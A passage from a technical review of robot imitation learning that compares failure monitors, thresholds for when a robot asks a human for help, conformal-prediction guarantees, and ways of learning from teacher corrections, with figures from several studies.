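Here c_t is the centre of the tube at time t, r_t is its radius, and the matrix A_t rotates and rescales the ellipsoid into a ball. The score is 0 at the centre of the tube and 1 at its edge. The teacher might take over when the score rises above 0.8 and give control back when it falls below 0.5.

The robot may act differently from the teacher as long as it stays well inside the tube. This helps with the peg problem, provided the teacher's paths spread out over the empty table and converge at the hole.

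Lemmel and colleagues compared TubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that uses separate limits for taking over and giving back control. They counted how often control changed hands before the robot could do the task alone.

| Simulated task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on four legs | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Running on two legs | 536 | 109 | 84 |
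| Balancing one pole | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |
| Balancing two linked poles | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix gives different switch counts for the same tasks, such as 10 for TubeDAgger on the four-legged robot, and does not explain the discrepancy. TubeDAgger has the lowest count or ties for it in both versions, so the reduction in switching is more certain than its size. But on the two-legged robot, TubeDAgger's policy earned about 10% less reward than LazyDAgger's and 15% less than EnsembleDAgger's.

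Lemmel and colleagues write that their method does not need its thresholds tuned for each task, but the choice of thresholds still affects performance. In one set of tests with a two-legged robot, the policy earned a reward of about 7,300 with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, and less than zero with thresholds of 0.9 and 1.0.

It would be hard to build such a tube from a person's demonstrations. The teachers in these tests were trained programs, which the software could run in batches of 512 from any starting states it chose. The score also depends on knowing how far through the task the robot is. If an arm pauses for two seconds and then carries on perfectly, the software compares it with the wrong part of the tube. The tube only shows where the teacher tends to go, so a state outside it may be harmless, and one inside it may be dangerous if a person has walked up to the table.

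### Monitors that learn from successful runs

The newest monitors work with policies that generate a whole series of movements at once. One example is a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a monitor for such policies that needs recordings of successful runs only. They argue that failures are too varied to collect in advance. On the simple task of putting a square onto a peg, a single policy dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in several ways, or never picked it up.

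FAIL-Detect can use several scores, including logpZO, which its researchers developed. For logpZO, a network learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If the network transforms a new observation into Z, the score is |Z|². Familiar observations should land near the centre of the distribution and unfamiliar ones far from it.

Another score uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on data from successful runs. The score is the squared difference between their outputs, which tends to be larger on inputs that the second network was not trained on.

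Xu and colleagues tested failure detectors in simulation and on real robots. Learned scores like these were the most consistent, and FAIL-Detect caught failures more accurately and sooner than earlier detectors. Some of the real-robot tests suited a novelty score well. In one, a robot that had learned to fold a red towel started with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it. Its training data included neither the crumpled starting position nor the spatula. The robot usually failed under these new conditions, so novelty was a good sign of failure.

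The link is weaker for VLAs. As *SAFE* points out, they often face tasks that are new to them, which they may still complete.

### Monitors that learn from failures

SAFE, the detector that the paper presents, learns from both successful and failed runs. The researchers found that when π0-FAST, a variant of π0, was failing, its internal features moved into the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network g to recognise this. In one version, the score adds up the network's outputs over the run so far:

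s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where e₁ to e_t are the feature vectors up to time t and σ (sigma) squeezes each output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. Nobody has to mark the moment when a run went wrong.

The researchers tested SAFE in simulation with three vision-language-action models, keeping some tasks out of its training. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, its two versions reached AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on training tasks and 0.77 and 0.78 on new ones. The best nearest-neighbour score on the same features reached 0.81 on training tasks and 0.74 on new ones. Learning from failures therefore added almost nothing to the AUC on training tasks and about 0.04 on new ones.

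Lyu and colleagues later tested SAFE and FAIL-Detect against their own distance score on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. They ran π0 500 times on each of four groups of tasks. These are the AUCs on tasks that the detectors had not seen:

| Group of LIBERO tasks | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | Distance score from SentryVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spatial | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
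| Goal | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| LIBERO-10, the long tasks | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

All three detectors work very well on the first group of tasks and perform close to chance on the second. Lyu and colleagues had a stake in their own method, but it did poorly on the same tasks as the others. A high AUC on one group of tasks does not guarantee a high AUC on another, even with the same policy in the same simulator.

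A real robot may also face clutter, new objects and unfamiliar wording in its instructions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training data and to the data used to set its threshold. They then tested the original and retrained detectors on a real arm under larger changes. They averaged each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, over a range of thresholds.

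| Policy on the real arm | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The scores in the last column are high because more than half the runs failed, so an alarm that went off on every run was right more than half the time. Such an alarm has no practical use, but with π0 it scored higher than both detectors because they missed so many failures. At a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, SAFE's F1 score with π0 was only 0.17, which means it caught about one failure in ten if false alarms were indeed rare. SAFECAST scored 0.30.

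### Following the objects

Some failures look normal to all of these monitors. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate moves smoothly among familiar objects. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, therefore track the gripper and each object in the camera image. Their more accurate score is

S(t) = Σᵢ Dᵢ(t) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |ρᵢⱼ(t) − ρ̄ᵢⱼ|

Dᵢ measures how far object i has strayed from its closest demonstrated path, with recent movement counting most. For each pair of objects, the second sum compares the correlation between their movements, ρᵢⱼ, with the average correlation in the demonstrations, ρ̄ᵢⱼ. A misplaced cup can raise the total even if a cup was in that exact spot in some demonstration, because its position relative to the other objects is wrong.

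Rolland and colleagues tested the score on four tasks from BotFails, an existing collection of robot failures, and on two new tasks, table setting and sorting waste on a moving belt. They compared it with logpZO from FAIL-Detect and with a simpler method that checks the shape of each object's path against the demonstrations. The table gives the share of time steps that each method flagged.

| Method | BotFails: failure steps flagged | BotFails: normal steps flagged | New tasks: failure steps flagged | New tasks: normal steps flagged |
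|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-WATCHDOG | 80% | 12% | 75% | 9% |
| Path shape | 54% | 13% | 70% | 8% |
| logpZO | 89% | 73% | 74% | 37% |

On the new tasks, most of the benefit came from tracking objects at all, since the simpler method did nearly as well. On the moving belt, the simpler method did better.

The thresholds behind these figures were so sensitive that, in principle, they would allow 80–95% of normal runs to set off an alarm at some point. Less sensitive thresholds would give logpZO fewer false alarms, but it would also catch fewer failures. Even 9% would mean frequent calls if every flagged step called a person, because the cameras recorded 15 to 30 frames per second.

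Robot-WATCHDOG needs separate, solid objects, so it does not suit folding towels or pouring water. It also tracks only the centre of each object, so it cannot detect that a cup in the right place is upside down.

### Warning before the failure or after it

A monitor with a high detection rate can still warn a person too late. The Robot-WATCHDOG figures count time steps at which something has already gone wrong. In one example from *SAFE*, a robot drops a pot halfway through a run, and its features enter the failure region as it starts to fail. An alarm at that moment is too late to prevent the drop, though it can still bring someone to pick up the pot.

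Lyu and colleagues' trials at the edge of the workspace are stronger evidence that the monitor can give early warning, because it paused the arm before the failure in most of them.

### How well a VLA's confidence matches success

It would be simpler to use the policy's own confidence. Some VLAs, such as the open-source OpenVLA, divide each part of an action into a fixed set of options and give every option a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the probability of the chosen option for each of the D parts and average them:

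c_t = (1/D) Σ_d max_k p_t,k^(d)

where p_t,k^(d) is the probability of option k for part d at time t. An average can hide one very uncertain part. If six parts have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper has 0.30, the overall confidence is still 0.86.

A robot's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that the robot completes 80% of the runs in which its confidence is 80%. Calibrated confidence may still not distinguish good runs from bad. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use that number to decide which run to interrupt.

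Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs on LIBERO, running each model 500 times on each task group. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, confidence before the first movement tended to match success better on the tasks the models did well. UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern.

OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a run and then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel explain that the model's probabilities describe the next action, not the outcome of the task. For example, after knocking over a bottle that it cannot pick up again, a robot may still assign a high probability to its next arm movement.

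In one run, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack, and its confidence gave a useful early warning by dropping below the threshold before the gripper touched the bottle and knocked it over. In another run, confidence fell below the threshold while the robot was gripping an object, but the robot still succeeded. These thresholds also depended on the percentage of the run completed, which the researchers could calculate only after the run ended.

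Averaging a model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction can make its confidence more accurate. Zollo and Zemel used 20 versions of each instruction, while the robot acted on the original wording. For OpenVLA, this reduced the gap between confidence and success rate by up to about 40%.

Other tests suggest that this kind of confidence does not reliably warn of failure. In *SAFE*'s tests, the average probability of OpenVLA's chosen options had an AUC of 0.44 on familiar tasks and 0.52 on new ones, no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues got 0.49 with π0 and 0.83 with a later version of OpenVLA, though the 0.83 is based on only 26 failures in 600 runs.

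### Unfamiliar states and injuries

All of these signals depend on data from the robot's or teacher's past runs, so they are least reliable in the unfamiliar states where a warning matters most. A distance score should still rise in those states, but a learned estimate of success or failure may be high or low because its training data doesn't constrain it there.

More varied training data helps only partly. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting, table texture and wording all together, the detector generally did worse than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They warn that performance may still drop when the robot meets a change outside the training set.

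Even with better data, a failure detector would not be an injury detector. SAFE's training labels record only whether the robot completed the task, so if an arm knocks someone's hand aside and still delivers the cup, training lowers the failure score for that run. Robot-WATCHDOG tracks the gripper and task-relevant objects, so a hand reaching across the table would not directly affect its score unless an engineer had added hands to the list of tracked objects.

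Lyu and colleagues present their monitor as an addition to the robot's low-level safety controllers, which work closer to the motors. The protective stop halted the arm in the four trials at the edge of the workspace in which the monitor did not halt it in time.

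## How is the threshold for asking set?

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a monitor's score triggers a request for help. If it is low, the robot asks early and often, and the teacher spends much of the day answering calls about harmless situations. Raising it frees the teacher for other work, but the robot will then continue into some states where it drops or breaks something. Reducing both needless requests and missed dangers requires a score that better distinguishes dangerous states from harmless ones, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

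### What an intervention costs

Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the teacher as

B = C(L + I)

C is the average number of times per run that control passes from the robot to the teacher. L is the delay that each intervention adds, counting both handovers, and I is the average number of actions the teacher performs before giving control back. L and I are in time steps, with one action per step.

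*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compares a teacher who takes over ten times for two actions each with one who takes over twice for ten actions each. Both perform 20 actions, but each takeover also adds L steps for the teacher to put down other work, understand the situation and later hand back control. The total burden is 10L + 20 steps for the first teacher and 2L + 20 for the second. If L is 30, that is 320 steps compared with 80.

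The formula for burden leaves out the time a teacher spends watching, so it understates the burden of human-gated methods. It also leaves out the consequences of failure, so a robot that never asks for help has a burden of zero however often it fails.

### A stricter test for returning control

With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth whenever the score hovers around it. Thermostats avoid similar switching by using two thresholds with a gap between them, which engineers call hysteresis. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off only at 21.

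SafeDAgger has no gap. It uses the same classifier to decide when the teacher takes over and when the robot resumes. LazyDAgger has two thresholds, β_H and a smaller one, β_R:

- The robot asks for help when the classifier predicts that its action would differ from the teacher's by β_H or more.
- The robot takes control back when the actual difference is less than β_R.

Suppose the difference over six steps is 11, 9, 11, 9, 6 and 2 millimetres. With a single threshold of 10 millimetres, the teacher takes over twice, for one step each time. If the difference has to fall below 3 millimetres before the robot resumes, the teacher takes over once and keeps control until the last step.

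During an intervention, the teacher is already supplying actions, so LazyDAgger can use the actual difference between those actions and the ones the policy would have taken. This avoids ending interventions too early because the classifier wrongly predicts that the robot is ready.

LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the teacher's actions so that the recordings cover more of the states around the problem. With a human teacher, this could reintroduce a mild form of the trouble Kelly and colleagues described in DAgger, because the robot no longer does exactly what the person commands.

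Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the teacher. It switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger again switched less often but needed more teacher actions. But a gap between thresholds does not guarantee few switches. In later tests by Lemmel and colleagues, LazyDAgger switched more often than both methods it was compared with on all four tasks.

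### ThriftyDAgger's budget

Engineers have to tune LazyDAgger's thresholds for each task. ThriftyDAgger instead starts from a budget, α_h, which is the share of time steps at which the teacher is willing to receive a request. The robot asks for help if either of these is true:

- Novelty(s) > δ_h
- Risk(s, π_R(s)) > β_h

It takes control back only when both of these are true:

- ‖π_R(s) − π_H(s)‖² < δ_r
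- Risk(s, π_R(s)) < β_r

Here π_R(s) is the robot's action in state s and π_H(s) is the teacher's. Novelty is the disagreement within the ensemble, and risk is one minus the estimated chance of success. The program sets the four thresholds from past data:

| Threshold | Value |
|---|---|
| δ_h, novelty for asking | The (1 − α_h) quantile of novelty over all states the robot has visited |
| β_h, risk for asking | The (1 − α_h) quantile of risk over the same states |
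| δ_r, action difference for returning | The average difference in states where the teacher was in control |
| β_r, risk for returning | The median risk over all states the robot has visited |

For example, with a budget of 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, the program sorts the 10,000 risk values and sets β_h just below the highest 100. It sets the novelty threshold the same way.

The budget applies to each signal separately, so the total switching rate can be up to twice the budget. In the experiment below, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%.

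The median is a strict threshold for returning control. Because estimated risk also falls as the robot gets closer to its goal, the teacher may have to keep control until well into the task. This may be why ThriftyDAgger's interventions were long, at about 50 teacher actions each, compared with 5 for SafeDAgger.

### Results on a ring and a cable

Hoque and colleagues tested the rule on their simulated ring-threading task. A person gave 30 demonstrations and then made corrections with a keyboard. Each interactive method trained for 10,000 time steps. The figures for interventions and teacher actions are averages per successful training run.

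| Method | Interventions | Teacher actions | Successes without help | Successes with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
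| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy did best, but it also learned from more than twice as many teacher actions per run as HG-DAgger's. The extra data may explain some of its advantage but cannot explain all of it, since the version without novelty used 35.1 teacher actions per run and still succeeded only 49 times.

The last column shows how well each method requests help when the robot needs it. With LazyDAgger, the robot could ask for help at any time but still failed 9 of 20 runs, so it either missed dangers or asked too late.

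The researchers also trained a surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 unaided attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Behaviour cloning failed all 15, so the corrections clearly helped.

### When longer interventions pay off

The burden formula shows when ThriftyDAgger's few, long interventions are worth it. Multiplying it out gives B = C·L + C·I, and C·I is the number of teacher actions per run, which is already in the table. In the ring task, the burdens are therefore:

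- ThriftyDAgger: 0.88L + 43.6
- SafeDAgger: 3.89L + 19.8
- LazyDAgger: 1.46L + 13.2

ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than SafeDAgger when 3.01L is more than 23.8, that is, when the delay L is more than about 8 steps. It burdens the person less than LazyDAgger only when L is more than about 52 steps. If the robot takes ten steps a second, these thresholds are about 0.8 seconds for SafeDAgger and 5 seconds for LazyDAgger. A person who has to stop writing a report and work out why a ring is stuck probably needs more than 5 seconds, but an operator who is already looking at the right screen might not.

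These break-even points are rough because the counts varied a lot between runs. ThriftyDAgger's 43.6 teacher actions had a standard deviation of 24.5. The same calculation against HG-DAgger gives a break-even point of about 38 steps, but it doesn't account for HG-DAgger's teacher having to watch the whole run.

### A budget limits requests, not danger

Setting the threshold at a quantile of past scores fixes roughly how often the robot asks, but not how much danger it accepts. Suppose two robots have each visited 10,000 states, and one would fail from 20 of them and the other from 2,000. With a budget of 0.01, each robot's risk threshold sits just below its 100 highest scores. Even if the scores ranked every state perfectly, the better robot would flag 80 states from which it would have succeeded. The worse one would leave 1,900 dangerous states unflagged, though the teacher might already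 have been in control in some of them.

Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That makes sense for planning shifts, but a lower budget raises the thresholds. The robot would then carry on alone at night in states where it would ask for help during the day, even though those states are no safer at night.

AIM, by Cai and colleagues, requests help for roughly the top 5% of scores and has the same limitation. HG-DAgger's threshold at least starts from the teacher's judgement of danger, since it is based on the doubt recorded when the teacher took over.

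A budget can also control how much data the teacher provides. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), the robot uses a model that estimates task progress to decide when to ask for help. Each round ends after the teacher has given a fixed number of corrections, and engineers then retrain the policy. This limits the teacher's work without changing the threshold, which still has to be justified some other way.

### Conformal prediction

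Conformal prediction calculates the threshold from past examples and an error rate that the user chooses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a simple version for failure alarms, based on the monitor's highest score in each calibration run.

Suppose engineers have recorded 19 successful runs and want false alarms on at most 10% of future successful runs. They sort the 19 highest scores from low to high. With N runs and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

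k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th lowest score. Now a new successful run takes place. If nothing sets it apart from the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It crosses the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With ten calibration runs, a new run has a 2/11 chance (18%) of exceeding the ninth lowest score, even though only 10% of the calibration runs did. Rolland and colleagues leave out this correction in Robot-WATCHDOG and therefore call their error rate approximate. A strict limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration runs.

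Using each run's highest score makes the limit apply to the whole run. A limit on each step would not be enough, because rare false alarms add up over a long run, as rare errors do. Similarly, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that a system's confidence can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole run. For example, when two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 90% of runs if their errors always coincide, but in only 80% if they never do.

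The method's guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. A monitor that produced random numbers would still raise a false alarm on only 10% of successful runs, but it would also catch only 10% of the failures. The usefulness of a conformal guarantee therefore depends on which event it limits, and robot researchers have applied such guarantees to quite different events.

### Asking which bowl to use

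*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability. For calibration, people label the correct option in a few hundred scenarios, and the program records one minus the probability that the model gave that option. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is the conformal threshold for these scores. With q = 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, so if the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If only one option remains, the robot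 carries it out.

KnowNo guarantees that the remaining options will include the correct next step at the chosen rate. For tasks with several steps, it scores each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The guarantee extends to finishing the task only if the person answers correctly, the robot can carry out the steps, and new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.

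In the kitchen experiment, which had a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, which shows why the robot's own skill matters. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. However, it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

A worse language model mainly leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the kitchen scenarios, it still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked a question in 86% of scenarios, up from 67%.

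### Act, ask or hand over

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot samples ten possible action sequences from its policy, and a world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts what the cameras would show after each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words. A second one estimates how likely each description is to match the instruction, and how likely it is that none of them do. Conformal prediction removes the unlikely options, and the robot's response depends on what is left:

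- **One action sequence:** the robot carries it out.
- **Several options:** the robot asks a question, such as whether the person wants the block in the left or the right hole.
- **Only "none of the above":** the robot asks a person to take control, and engineers use the recordings to train a small additional policy that adjusts the original one's actions.

The remaining options are guaranteed to include every correct one at the chosen rate, which was 85% in the experiments. This guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. If the world model predicts that a peg will slide into its hole but the real peg jams, the robot may be confident and wrong.

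The table shows the average share of each run that counted as intervention.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of intervention because answering one is easier than steering a robot. But a question still interrupts the person, so the small advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task could disappear if L is large. However, HG-DAgger's teacher also has to watch the robot, which these figures don't include.

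### Following a teacher who changes

Calibration data can go out of date because the teacher starts doing the task differently. ConformalDAgger, which Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed for this situation, updates its uncertainty during the run. Around each action that the robot proposes, it draws an interval that should contain the teacher's action at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Whenever the teacher acts, the program adjusts the width q:

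q_new = q + (γ/p)(err − α)

The value of err is 1 if the teacher's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). α is the target error rate, γ (gamma) sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. The width therefore settles where there is one miss for every nine hits. Dividing by p gives each observation more weight when feedback is rare. If the teacher does nothing, the width stays the same.

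The robot asks for help when the interval gets wider than a threshold τ. In a simulated task, the teacher suddenly began placing a cup somewhere else. The share of time under teacher control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, and ConformalDAgger's retrained policy matched the new behaviour more closely. On a real arm, the teacher switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to zigzags. ConformalDAgger again asked for much more help and learned a clearer zigzag.

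When the teacher did not change, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well. They also did so when only the robot's starting position changed.

The guarantee covers how often, on average, the intervals contain the teacher's action over a very long series of steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and their simulated runs lasted at most 100 steps. The guarantee does not cover the decision to ask. The researchers chose τ by hand so that the robot would ask only a few questions in the first simulated runs.

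### A limit on false alarms

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. The first measures how unfamiliar recent observations are. The second is the entropy of many sampled action sequences, which is low when the samples form a few tight groups and high when they scatter. Entropy therefore causes fewer needless alarms than variance when a policy has learned several good ways to do the same thing.

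FIPER's guarantee limits the chance of an alarm at any point in a new successful run, under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It doesn't limit the number of failures that FIPER misses, because that would require examples of failures, which the method is designed to work without.

The researchers compared three kinds of threshold on five tasks. They averaged the results over settings intended to limit false alarms to between 1% and 10%.

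| Threshold | Covered by the guarantee? | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band that follows the usual course of the score | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| One constant value | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Separate quantile for each time step | No | 91% | 35% |

Of the three thresholds, the one without a guarantee caught the most failures. The other two missed 28% and 41% of failures, which is consistent with their guarantee.

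Their false alarm rates were also above the intended 10%. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the researchers changed the objects or starting positions in some test runs. The two real-robot tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to set a strict limit below about 9%.

When a failure could injure someone, the researchers suggest raising an alarm if either score is high. With a constant threshold, this caught 93% of failures but also raised an alarm on 57% of successful runs.

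### A limit on failed tasks

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from the share of tasks that may fail and let the rate of requests follow from it. This answers the main criticism of a budget. Their system, R2-VLA, looks up similar demonstrations in a memory while it works and gives them to a VLA as examples. A small network predicts how far the VLA's next action will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the prediction exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the program does the following:

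1. It runs a set of complete tasks with each candidate threshold, and an expert supplies the action whenever the robot asks.
2. It counts the failed tasks for each candidate.
3. It calculates how likely it would be to see so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly the maximum allowed, ε.
4. It keeps the candidate only if this probability is at most δ/K, where K is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of approving a bad threshold.
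5. Of the candidates it keeps, it picks the one with the fewest requests.

Suppose 20% of tasks may fail, δ is 5%, and each candidate threshold gets 100 trials. A single candidate can pass with up to 13 failures, because a robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 13 or fewer times only 4.7% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes by luck is higher, so the limit falls to nine failures.

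In simulation, the system met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of VLA and task group, and in the other it succeeded in 78.9% of runs, just short of the 80% target. The expert supplied the action at 14–66% of decision points. The timing of requests also mattered. With π0-FAST, R2-VLA succeeded in 72.0% of runs on average, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often but at random.

However, a robot can meet its target and still be unreliable. On the long tasks, π0-FAST had a target of only 40% and reached 42.7%, with the expert in control at two thirds of the decision points.

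The guarantee covers the robot and expert together, and the expert in these tests was a separately trained policy. A person who responds late would change the failure rate, so engineers would have to calibrate the threshold with real operators. Like SAFE's training labels, the guarantee concerns only whether the robot completes the task, not whether it hurts anyone.

### When the policy or the conditions change

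All the guarantees based on a fixed threshold assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. In the example with 19 runs, the new run had to be equally likely to take any rank. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their probabilities.

Learning from corrections breaks this assumption because it is meant to change what the robot does. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated with one policy's data is valid only for that policy. A retrained policy visits different states and may produce higher or lower scores in states the old policy also visited.

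In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) changed only the policy and kept both the physical system and the model that predicted its behaviour the same. After the largest change they tested, prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time contained it only 55% of the time.

Acting on the score can have the same effect without any retraining. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports tests of a threshold that a VLA's disagreement score was meant to exceed at 10% of planning steps. The score exceeded it at 15.6% of steps on ordinary runs and at 33.3% when a controller used the score to adjust the robot's behaviour. The rate was 39% when the researchers used the threshold from one group of LIBERO tasks on another. Like the controller's adjustments, a request for help changes what comes next, because the robot resumes from a state that the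 teacher chose.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Calibrate again.** Liu and colleagues run a fresh set of tasks after every update to the robot's memory, even though the VLA itself stays the same. This is cheap in simulation. On a real robot, ten candidate thresholds with 100 trials each would mean 1,000 runs with a teacher on call.
- **Reweight the old data.** Mittal and Gupta give more weight to calibration examples that are more common under the new policy, which brought coverage back to about 91%. This works only if the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes, so it would not correct for a worn gripper.
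- **Add a margin.** *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens a robot's safety distance according to how much the policy has changed. Keeping a greater distance from people is cautious. But raising the threshold of a failure alarm in the same way would make it miss more failures.
- **Limit the change.** *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) restricts how far a new policy's choices can depart from those of a policy already known to be safe, and uses the safe policy's data to decide how far is acceptable. The robot then improves more slowly, and engineers may still have to recalibrate if its surroundings change.

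A robot's conditions can also change without anyone intending it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. An engineer knows when a policy has been retrained, but may not notice that a camera has moved a few millimetres.

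Recalibrating takes many more runs when failures have to be rare. Under the test that Liu and colleagues use, with a single candidate threshold and δ at 5%, it takes 299 runs in a row without a failure to show that at most 1% of tasks fail. Showing that at most 0.1% fail takes 2,995, and the count starts again each time the policy changes.

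## What does the robot learn from a correction, and what does that assume about the teacher?

Each intervention gives engineers new data, so they keep retraining the policy. The recording covers what the robot did before the takeover, what the teacher did while in control, and how the run ended. Learning rules differ in how reliable they assume the teacher is. Some train the policy to copy every corrective action, while others use a correction as a hint about where a better solution might be.

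Relying on the teacher makes learning fast, because a few good corrections can fix a mistake, but the robot also picks up the teacher's bad habits. If the robot relies less on the teacher, it needs another way to tell good actions from bad ones, usually a reward for completing the task, and it has to practise more.

### Copying the teacher's actions

DAgger and HG-DAgger train the policy to copy the teacher's actions, which assumes that each action was the right one in its state. They also give every recorded action the same weight. If 500 of 10,000 recorded actions are corrections, the corrections get only 5% of the total weight, even though they cover the situations in which the robot needed help.

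Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives corrections more influence. It uses weighted behaviour cloning, which minimises the average of

−w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

where w(s, a) is the weight of the recorded action a in state s. An action with a weight of 5 counts as much as five actions with a weight of 1. IWR sorts the data into interventions and everything else, and sets the weights so that interventions make up half of the total. The other half includes the robot's own actions. The policy therefore keeps practising what already works, but it also copies the mistakes that led to each takeover.

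Copying goes wrong when a teacher's action gets the robot out of trouble but is a poor way to do the task. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake at the last moment, when it should have learned not to get so close. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

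### Leaving out the two seconds before a takeover

In Sirius, Liu and colleagues still copy the teacher's corrections, but they also use the timing of each takeover to decide which of the robot's own actions to copy. They sort the data into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, and all its other actions. Each class c gets the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

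where P(c) is the class's share of the recordings and P\*(c) is the share that it should have in training. Interventions get half of the total, the actions just before a takeover get nothing, and demonstrations keep their original share. The robot's other actions make up the rest.

Suppose the recordings are 20% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% pre-intervention actions and 65% other robot actions. The last column shows what IWR would do with the same data.

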